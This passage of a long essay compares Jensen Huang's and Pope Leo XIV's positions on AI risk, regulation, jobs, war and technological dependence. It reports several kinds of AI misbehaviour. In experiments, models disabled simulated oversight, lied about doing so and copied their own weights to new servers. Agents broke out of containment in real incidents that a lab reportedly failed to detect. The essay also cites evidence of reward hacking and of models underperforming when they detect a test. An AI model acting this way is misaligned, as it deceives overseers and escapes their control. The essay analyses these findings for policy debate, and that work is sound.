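When Nvidia announced the alliance, it acknowledged that people can misuse open models, weaken their safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. It argued that closed systems carry such risks too, and that defenders need open models. Hugging Face's experience supports the second point, since it used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 for work that closed tools had blocked. However, attackers can also run such models as they wish. Nvidia also has a financial interest in open-weight models because, as Nolan observed, their developers still spend their hardware budgets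 on its chips.

Containment also depends on developers choosing to use it. Nvidia wrote on its blog that the internet did not become safe by "requiring that web developers promise to be good," yet its platform relies on a similar promise from the labs to use its safeguards. The main practical argument for making such safeguards compulsory is that labs can otherwise choose not to use them.

The Straits Times reported that Huang would stop supplying chips to a customer that was building unsafe AI, though he would talk to the company first and still considered current fears overblown. This remedy needs no law, and for a lab that depends on Nvidia, it is a more serious threat than a guideline. But it affects only future deliveries, because Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips it has already sold. Nvidia would also have to judge its own customers, with billions of dollars in sales at stake.

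These gaps do not justify rejecting the platform, because partial protection is still useful. If Nvidia's software stopped four out of five accidental break-ins, four companies would avoid what happened to Hugging Face, regardless of what criminals did elsewhere.

A more serious worry is that containment could make labs overconfident and lead them to run riskier tests, just as drivers with better brakes sometimes follow the car ahead more closely. If the platform stopped 81 per cent of break-outs, as in the same illustrative figures, labs would have to run more than five times as many equally dangerous tests before break-ins rose above their previous level. But labs might also test more capable agents, and the platform might then stop a smaller share of break-outs.

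## Whether governments should act on disasters that have not happened

Leo and Huang disagree most deeply about whether governments should act on harm that has not happened. Leo wanted leaders to consider "what could be down the road" as well as past harm, while Huang asked governments to regulate actual harm and leave hypothetical harm alone. Better containment software would not resolve this disagreement, since it deals with a kind of break-in that has already happened.

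Huang does not apply his rule everywhere. He accepts that the United States should keep sensitive technology from its adversaries, and export controls are based largely on what an adversary might do with a chip. He objects specifically to acting on the prediction that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control, because he thinks that prediction has no scientific basis.

### What experts have estimated

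In February 2026 a large international team, advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, published a review of the evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues called the likelihood uncertain and judged that the systems of late 2025 could not cause such an outcome.

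For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. But a catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so these answers are not estimates of the chance of human extinction.

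The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the scenario with slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the one with rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

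Two older surveys asked about extinction itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about extinction from any cause and compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

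| Who answered | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | Medians of 6% and 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
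| AI experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | Medians of 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 |
| AI experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | Medians of 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions, but it also matters who answers them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Researchers who work on AI safety may be too, because people who expect AI to be harmless have less reason to enter the field.

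Hubinger's estimate resembles those of some other prominent people in AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 per cent, the top of Geoffrey Hinton's range. Dario Amodei's figure of 25 per cent was for things going "really, really badly," which need not mean extinction. But Hubinger's estimate is far above that of the 2026 panel. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying at twice that, over less than half the time.

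### What the estimates rest on

Forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, so they have to combine judgements about several steps. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must give it the access it needs. If one forecaster puts the chances of these at 50, 20 and 30 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, the combined chance is 3 per cent. Another who says 80, 50 and 50 per cent gets 20 per cent. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore produce estimates that differ almost sevenfold.

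Experiments give forecasters some evidence about these steps. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs." Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such results as evidence about separate abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

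*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on current evidence. It found emerging evidence of deception and of "reward hacking," in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The evidence on whether models understand their own situation was highly contested. The review attributed its rating to immature testing methods and warned against reading it as a finding of low risk. The rating gives little support to any confident estimate of the risk, whether 0 or 10 per cent.

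The break-ins of 2026 add evidence from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues used only research published before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By late 2026 the best agents often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The agents' break-ins had real victims, and OpenAI reportedly failed to detect its agents, which weakens the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

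However, the incidents were far from a permanent loss of control. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models "low." His estimate is about future systems that might improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control, so an attack by today's agents is only indirect evidence for it.

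How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends partly on their starting estimate. Suppose a person gave catastrophe a 1 per cent chance before the break-ins and thinks such events are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By the rules of probability, their estimate should rise to about 2 per cent. If they had started at 10 per cent, it should rise to about 18 per cent. If they had started at exactly zero, it would stay at zero, because doubling zero gives zero.

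The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people never to give a probability of zero to anything logically possible. He named this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. As Dina observed, the AI labs do not give a probability of zero either.

Huang may have been rounding, since the panel's estimate of 0.08 per cent by 2030 if progress is slow also rounds to zero. His figure is defensible as a rough description of the next four years under that condition. But AI advanced quickly in 2026, and the panel's estimate for rapid progress is more than ten times as high. A law passed now would also apply to systems that companies build after 2030, which his figure does not cover.

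### A worked example

The world has about 8.2 billion people. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all of them, and a rule would cut that chance to 0.9 per cent. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 8.2 million lives in expectation (8.2 billion × 0.001). This is the average if history could run many times, though in any single run the rule would save either everyone or nobody.

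If the true chance is zero, the rule saves no lives and its whole cost is wasted. If the chance is 0.01 per cent and the rule again removes a tenth of it, the rule saves an expected 82,000 lives. So if Huang's estimate of zero is slightly too low, the rule would be worth considering, but that would not justify every rule.

The argument also applies to disasters that would kill only part of humanity. The 2026 panel's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity is about 820 million people. Reducing the chance of a disaster that large by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 820,000 lives in expectation.

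All these figures assume that the rule works. If a strict national law drove AI research to a less careful country, it could raise the risk from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent and cause 8.2 million more deaths in expectation. Supporters of a rule therefore have to show both that the danger exists and that the rule would reduce it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made a related complaint that Jacob Coxon, in the warning he published when he resigned from Anthropic, did not say what people were supposed to do.

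Saeri and colleagues offer some evidence that safeguards would help. When they asked their experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations," the number of risks the experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5, though none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent. But the experts were judging precautions in general, not a particular law, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

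### Objections to the calculation

Anyone can invent a probability of human extinction and multiply it by the world's 8.2 billion people to get a large expected death toll. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you give his threat even a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so by this reasoning you should hand over your wallet. Opponents of regulation can do the same by inventing a chance that safety rules will lead to human extinction by delaying the AI needed to stop a plague.

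The objection is a good reason to distrust the precise figure of 8.2 million lives, but a weaker reason to reject precautions altogether. The mugger offers no evidence, whereas AI researchers can describe how control might fail, test parts of that account and change their minds. Their estimates are also not tiny. People insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 1 per cent a year. However, the estimates are too uncertain for a government to choose between two similar laws by comparing how many lives each is expected to save.

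Delay can also cause deaths, and the same calculation can include them. Suppose AI medicine would prevent a million deaths a year, and a rule delayed it by one year. If the rule also removed a tenth of the extinction risk, it would prevent more deaths than it caused only if that risk was above about 0.12 per cent. If it removed a hundredth, the risk would have to be above about 1.2 per cent. Huang can therefore argue against a slow and ineffective rule without claiming that the risk is zero. That claim matters more when a rule has few drawbacks, because even a small risk could then justify the rule.

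Some critics worry less about delayed cures than about neglect of present harms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Officials have limited time and may devote too much of it to distant dangers. But present and future harms sometimes require the same institutions. An inspector with the power to examine a lab's records could look for a biased algorithm or an uncontained experiment. This overlap does not answer the critics if a government devotes all its effort to distant dangers and never carries out inspections.

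Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but those that wait for conclusive proof may leave people unprotected. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in July. It added that science offers no guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. When the panel released its findings, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that "the cost of waiting is rising" (United Nations, 2026).

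Governments could partly avoid the dilemma with "if-then" rules. A law passed now could require that, if a test shows a model can break out of a standard container, its developer stop testing until an independent inspector approves a stronger container. Such a rule would place little burden on developers if the dangerous ability never appears. It would also rely on faults found in testing, a kind of evidence Huang accepts in engineering. It would work less well if a model could detect the test and underperform on it, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now often distinguish tests from real use.

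### Regulation before and after accidents

The United States began requiring companies to show that medicines were safe before selling them only after a disaster. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Existing law applied to the company, as Huang says it does to AI labs, but it gave the government no power to stop the sale beforehand.

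In 1938 Congress required safety evidence for new drugs. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and held up the application until doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States.

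By contrast, the US government licensed civilian nuclear reactors from the start, before any of them had suffered a serious accident. In 1957 researchers working for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, although they considered it extremely unlikely. Regulators wanted each reactor enclosed in a strong building that would hold in radioactive material if everything else failed. In 1979 about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The building kept most of the radioactive material inside, and investigators found no detectable effect on public health. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building.

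The drug case partly supports Huang. Congress knew exactly what had gone wrong, so it could write a rule that addressed the cause and also helped against thalidomide. But Congress could learn from the deaths only because nearly everyone survived. Waiting for a disaster before regulating cannot work for extinction, and it is a poor method for any accident that kills millions.

The nuclear case supports Leo's view that a government can usefully act on a predicted accident. But it also shows that caution can do harm. Safety rules helped to make reactors slow and expensive to build, though experts disagree about how much, and coal plants kill far more people than reactors do for each unit of electricity. Reactor designers also knew from physics that a core without cooling would overheat, so they could design a building for that failure. Nobody can yet describe as exactly how a future AI system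 would escape human control. Early rules are therefore easier to justify for a known failure, such as a badly isolated test, than for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

### Arguments from motive

Each side has also accused the other of bad faith. Hong quoted Huang as saying of those who warn about the end of the world that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons," though Huang added that he did not know their motives. At the Goldman Sachs conference, Huang had asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Axios pointed out that the fewer restrictions governments place on AI, the more chips Huang can sell. A White House official accused Democrats of using these fears to win votes.

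All of them have something to gain. Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world in September. Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that Axios said could value it at $2 trillion, and a reputation for caution could attract customers and investors. Democrats went on to win the midterm elections in November. The Trump administration had an interest in the opposite message, because AI investment was helping the economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter.

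Anthropic's finances make its motives hard to judge. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. With these commitments, Anthropic needs to grow quickly, so a real slowdown would be dangerous for it, and warnings that attracted customers without slowing anyone down would suit it much better.

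Huang told CBS that the AI leaders were not asking for more laws but "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He may have meant competition law, which an agreement between rival labs to slow down could break. Companies could indeed use a safety pact to protect themselves from competitors. But Hong also reported that Amodei had proposed independent safety evaluators and common standards, which would place more demands on labs.

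A motive for making a claim is a reason to check the claim, not to reject it. Companies that sell fire extinguishers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Whether AI can escape human control does not depend on what Anthropic gains from the warning or on Nvidia's profits. Motives matter most when outsiders cannot examine the evidence themselves, for example when a company reports the results of secret tests.

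Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more trust. Hubinger wrote that his employer did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A company about to sell shares would be unlikely to promote itself that way. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. They probably know more, but they may also own more shares, so his remark does not show whether their worry comes from knowledge or financial interest.

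Huang's optimism may be just as sincere. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book," meaning that his opinions suited his investments, but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist." Many who disagree with Huang have no AI product to sell.

### Whether worried researchers should stop working on AI

Huang told Fortune that people who expect AI to end in catastrophe should stop working on it. Axios imagined a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not know how to make it safe. Most people would expect Boeing to stop building that aircraft, which is why Huang's challenge is appealing.

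Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years doing research there and at OpenAI, having concluded that the companies were more focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic, although both had publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team to reduce the danger, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

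Those who stay can answer that no lab can cancel AI the way Boeing could cancel its own aircraft. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would continue, and if the most worried researchers resigned, less worried ones would replace them. If a careful lab's presence would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, its employees do good by staying. But if its presence makes rivals hurry and raises the risk to 11 per cent, they should leave. Nobody knows which is true, and employees at every competing lab can tell themselves that the other labs are worse.

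The answer is stronger for a researcher who looks for signs of deception in models than for one who makes models more powerful, though safety research can also help a lab sell its products. Huang's advice is also hard to reconcile with his support for whistleblowers, since a company has whistleblowers only if worried people work there.

A lab that stays in the AI race for the sake of safety should at least be willing to slow down when it can. Amodei argues that companies need more time to establish precautions. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment,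 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research greater capabilities.

The delay is costly for a company with Anthropic's bills, so it is some evidence of sincerity. It probably has little effect on the danger, because smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

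Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, people who take the danger seriously had made a charge similar to Huang's. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Some supporters of faster AI development signed too, so the signatories did not all share the same fears.

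Huang and the organisers both see a gap between what Anthropic says and what it does. To close it, Huang wants the company to stop frightening people, while the organisers want it to act on its warnings. The gap does not establish which of them is right about the danger, because a company can fail to act on a warning even when the warning is true.

A legal limit would remove much of Anthropic's excuse, because it would also bind the rivals the company says it cannot stop. Worried labs therefore have a good reason to ask for one, and their support for a specific, enforceable law would test their sincerity better than resignations would. Huang could still oppose that law without doubting their motives, by showing that it would not reduce the risk or would cause more deaths than it prevented.

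## Whether the two men want the same thing

Huang believes that he and the pope have the same goal. Kahn quoted him as saying that everyone cares about the "same thing," which he defined as "an optimistic future where this technology has great positive impact in society," which people pursue with "great responsibility, safety, and accountability."

People can share a goal and still disagree about which harms count against it, which means are acceptable, and who decides whether those means have worked. A mayor and a property developer may both want a thriving town, but the developer measures success by how many flats are built, while the mayor also considers how many families had to move away.

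### What each man hopes for

Leo could accept Huang's definition as it stands. He has told people not to fear AI and hopes it will improve medicine. Huang spoke of benefits to society, not to Nvidia or its customers.

But Leo is more specific than Huang about what a good society is. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) starts from human dignity, which he says every person has because God created and loves them, regardless of ability, wealth or achievement. He calls the idea that people must earn their worth "particularly insidious" (paragraphs 50 to 53). He derives the common good from dignity and, following the Second Vatican Council, defines it as the social conditions that allow people to reach their fulfilment, as groups and as individuals. He adds that it is more than the sum of individual benefits (paragraphs 60 and 61).

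By "great positive impact in society," Huang could mean a sum in which large gains for many people outweigh ruin for a few. Leo judges a society by whether everyone, especially the weakest, can live a dignified life (77). Huang did not say whether he meant a sum or a standard like Leo's, and nothing in his definition conflicts with Leo's.

Leo accepts that real transitions are uneven and cause conflict (153), and he wants the people in charge of them to protect those who stand to lose. He does not take his standard to the extreme of rejecting any invention that deprives somebody of a living, which would be unworkable because almost every important invention has done so.

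So the two men agree about the goal as far as Huang described it. But Amodei and Altman could also accept his definition, and they disagree with Huang on many things.

### Work and wages

In his published remarks, Huang answered the pope on safety and did not mention jobs. In the encyclical, Leo XIV treats work as part of human dignity because people develop through it and contribute to society, so he thinks financial help for the poor, though sometimes necessary, cannot be the only response to unemployment (149). He worries that AI can make jobs worse as well as eliminate them, because workers can lose their skills, be monitored constantly and have to keep pace with a machine (150). He already sees very high pay for a few specialists and falling wages for many others (151).

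He also includes the people whose work AI depends on. Some label data or screen disturbing material for very low wages. In some regions, children crush rock to extract materials for devices and microprocessors (173), which makes them part of the chip industry's supply chain.

Huang denies that AI will cause mass unemployment. IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026) reports that he told the G20 ministers in September that AI would automate tasks while the purpose of a job remained, so people would be "supercharged." A radiologist's purpose is to find out what is wrong with a patient, and reading a scan is one task among several. The distinction works well for jobs like that, but it is less reassuring for someone who spends all day resetting customers' passwords, because a company that automates the task has little reason to keep the job.

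In the same conversation, Huang predicted that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could arrive within a few years. He thought companies would still have to give such systems purpose and context. That may be right, but a company might need far fewer people to do this than it once needed to carry out the tasks.

Fore (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'* that Huang expected many of the new jobs to go to people who want to "make things with their hands." Data centres need electricians and plumbers. But if he meant jobs in the United States, even 500,000 would be about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 160 million that exist. Many construction jobs also end when the building is finished.

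Fortune (2026) reported that in June Huang had called for "new social norms" and advised everyone to use AI. That is sensible advice for an individual worker. Leo goes further and asks employers, whenever they introduce AI, to take verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain staff and give them a say (156).

### War

On 14 May, the day before he signed the encyclical, Leo spoke at La Sapienza University in Rome. According to Winfield and Santalucia's *Pope Leo warns of ‘spiral of annihilation’* (2026), he complained that military spending had risen at the expense of education and healthcare. He wanted closer monitoring of AI in military and civilian use, so that it "does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices."

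Leo XIV is more specific in the encyclical. He writes that investigators must be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision, and that the people who designed, trained, authorised and used it must answer for the result. He also writes that speed must never be the main reason for an irreversible act, and that attackers must not confuse civilians with combatants (199 and 200).

Huang did not mention war in his published reply to the pope. Nvidia does not make weapons, but armed forces and weapons laboratories use its chips. In October 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, announced that its next supercomputer for national security work, Mission, would run on Nvidia processors. Mission's defenders can point out that simulating nuclear weapons on supercomputers helps the United States maintain its warheads without test explosions, which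 it last carried out in 1992. Leo rejects the belief that security depends on nuclear deterrence (194), so he would object to the purpose of the work even if the computer ran safely.

Nvidia's products also reach armies it does not want to supply. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding an Nvidia Jetson module in a Russian attack drone that could search for and select targets by itself. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022. The Russian army and whoever supplied it with the module bear most of the blame, since no manufacturer can control every use of a small general-purpose computer.

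Containment would not resolve Leo's concern about war, because an agent that recommends targets could stay inside its sandbox and within its permissions and still cause a missile strike on the wrong house.

### Dependence on foreign technology

In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) told Catholic legislators on 21 August that AI could make poorer nations more dependent on wealthier ones and become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism." He also saw "a subtle form of domination" in algorithms that determine who is seen, and in companies that put their systems' efficiency before their workers' dignity. *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’* (Gioino, 2026) cites Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about the pope, as saying that popes often spend months highlighting different parts of a long encyclical in this way.

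In the encyclical, Leo XIV argues that technology companies, rather than states, hold the highest power in the digital world because they set the terms on which everyone else takes part (71 and 95). He gives the example of outsiders who collect medical records and genetic maps from poor regions, often in the name of aid or research, and can then influence who gets medicines and investment (178).

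Huang has a serious answer to this, though he did not give it in his published reply. He promotes "sovereign AI," which *I am giving you money!* (Basu, 2026) describes as the aim of each country controlling its own computing centres, data and models. "You can't outsource all of your intelligence to somebody else," Huang told the G20 ministers. Open-weight models make this much cheaper, because a country can start from a model that someone else has trained. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presents Nvidia's open models as a foundation that organisations can adapt with local data and run on infrastructure they control. A hospital in Nairobi could therefore adapt a medical model without sending its patients' records abroad, which would meet much of Leo's concern about health data. It could also keep using the model if the developer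 went bankrupt or withdrew it.

Nvidia has invested in the idea in Europe. At its Berlin conference on 21 October, Huang said the company had invested nearly $10 billion there over the past year and had announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the past week, according to trend.at's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026). Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75 per cent for the United States, according to McHugh's *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). Nvidia also backs the French company Mistral, which trained its open-weight Large 4 model on 4,000 Nvidia processors.

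The Mistral example also illustrates the main objection. Nolan pointed out that the hardware money goes to Nvidia no matter who develops an open-weight model. Countries seeking independence may end up "more reliant than ever on one American company," in Basu's words. Investors also worry that Nvidia is helping to finance its own customers, so some of the money it invests may come back as chip orders.

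Open weights free a country from depending on an AI lab, but not from depending on chip suppliers. A lab in California can cut off a foreign customer's access to a closed model overnight, but it cannot delete a model the customer has downloaded. Chips the country already owns will also keep working, but it can get newer ones only if Nvidia is willing to sell them and, often, if Washington permits the sale.

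Buying foreign equipment is not colonialism in itself. A country that imports turbines can still set its own electricity prices, as long as it could change suppliers if the current one made unreasonable demands. Switching away from Nvidia is possible but expensive, since programmers have spent nearly two decades writing software for its chips. The European investments are also weak evidence about the poorer nations Leo had in mind. Basu mentions projects in India, Malaysia and Africa but gives no sums.

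### Growth first or rules first

The two men agree about technical guardrails more than the exchange on the plane suggested. Leo XIV supports instilling values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible, and letting models set appropriate boundaries (198). But he does not think this is enough, because he argues that if a few companies choose the values, their morality will govern everyone who uses their systems (107). He also considers regulation insufficient on its own, and wants to free AI from monopolies and open it to public debate (110).

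Huang and Leo disagree about when rules should come. Basu reported that two days before the Berlin conference, Huang told Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive." Leo rejects the idea that an economy should first create wealth and leave politicians to distribute it afterwards. He thinks justice applies at every stage, from raw materials to consumption (162), and can require adopting AI more slowly (106).

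Huang has a point about Germany. A country without an AI industry will use systems designed abroad and may have little influence over them. But rules become harder to introduce once companies have built their businesses without them. Governments that now want age limits on social media have to impose them on platforms that already have millions of young users.

### Accountable to whom

Huang and Leo both use the word "accountability." The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it in 2007 as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question them, judge them and make sure they face consequences. Leo has a similar idea in paragraph 105. He wants people to be able to identify who must justify a decision, challenge the decision and obtain a remedy for harm, but he mentions no fines or other punishments.

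When Huang talked to Fortune about accountability, he did not say who would enforce it or what the penalty would be. The table compares forms of accountability that already exist or that he or others have proposed.

| Arrangement | To whom a company answers | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety audit that the company commissions | An auditor it has chosen | Whatever the contract covers | A bad report, if anyone publishes it |
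| Voluntary incident reporting, as in the SAFE proposal | The organisers of the scheme | Incidents it decides to report | None in law |
| Nvidia's threat to stop supplying chips | Nvidia | Building AI that Nvidia considers unsafe | No further deliveries |
| Lawsuit | A court | Harm that a victim can trace to the company | Damages |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Breaches of the Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

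A company's own auditors have the advantage of seeing confidential code, and they can find a fault before release, while a court usually has to wait until someone has been harmed. Huang also distrusts some of the people who ask for outside authority. In July he said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage," according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Large companies can indeed shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

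But Huang models his safety audits on financial audits, whose history supports the case for outside authority. American law requires publicly traded companies to have their accounts audited. Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, also earned large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors. Safety audits that closely followed this model would be compulsory, and an independent body would inspect the auditors.

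### An agent that works perfectly

Suppose an insurance company's claims office employs 1,000 people and is the main employer in a small town. The company buys an agent that can do all their work. The agent runs in a secure container, reads only the files it needs and makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. The company then closes the office.

The agent passes the tests that Huang has stated most clearly. It causes no cybersecurity incident, stays within its permissions and remains under the company's control, and its developer did not release it before it was ready. Huang has treated mass job losses as a false forecast and has not proposed rules for an employer that replaces its staff with AI, although his request that governments regulate "actual" harm might seem to cover jobs that have already been lost.

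Whether the agent has a "great positive impact in society" depends on whether one counts only the total gain or also who bears the losses. Suppose each employee earned $45,000 a year, or $45 million in all, and the agent costs $5 million a year. The company and its customers gain $40 million a year. If 700 of the staff find new jobs at 80 per cent of their old pay and the rest find nothing, the staff together lose $19.8 million a year. Society is $20.2 million a year better off, but the town has lost almost half of its main source of wages.

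Leo might object to the closure even though the total is positive. He writes that the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs" (152). The company also did nothing to retrain its staff or give them a say. Leo would not necessarily reject the agent itself, since he welcomes technology that relieves people of repetitive work. He might have accepted its use here if the company had trained the staff to visit customers after floods and fires and had let them help plan the change.

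No arrangement in the table would help the staff much, because the closure broke no rule about AI safety and an auditor would have approved the agent. Huang and Leo could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about whether the company had acted responsibly.

### Whether growth replaces the jobs

Huang's best reply is that one town gives a misleading picture. Customers who pay less for insurance spend the difference on other things, and that spending creates jobs elsewhere. About 40 per cent of American workers worked on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do today. If Congress had protected every farm job, the country would have been much poorer, with fewer nurses and engineers. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

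Some recent evidence also supports him. Hospitals' demand for radiologists has grown, despite Hinton's forecast. Call centres in the Philippines, which should be among the first workplaces to lose jobs to AI, kept adding workers in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI chatbots widely available.

But the new jobs may be worse than the old ones. Workers who lose their jobs often earn less in their next job, so Leo's worry about wages could prove right even without mass unemployment.

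The gains from growth may also be spreading less widely. Pay and benefits make up a smaller share of American national income than they did in 2000. If national income grew by 4 per cent while workers' share fell from 60 to 59 per cent, their total pay would still rise by about 2 per cent, but owners of capital would gain much more. Leo XIV warns that income from capital may replace income from labour (160).

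Growth may also come too late or in the wrong place for the people who lost their jobs. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas whose factories faced new competition from China after 1990. The country benefited from cheaper goods, but wages and employment in the worst-affected areas stayed low for at least a decade. A claims clerk of 55 would reach retirement age in that time. Huang may therefore be right about the total number of jobs in the country, and Leo may be right about the harm to particular towns.

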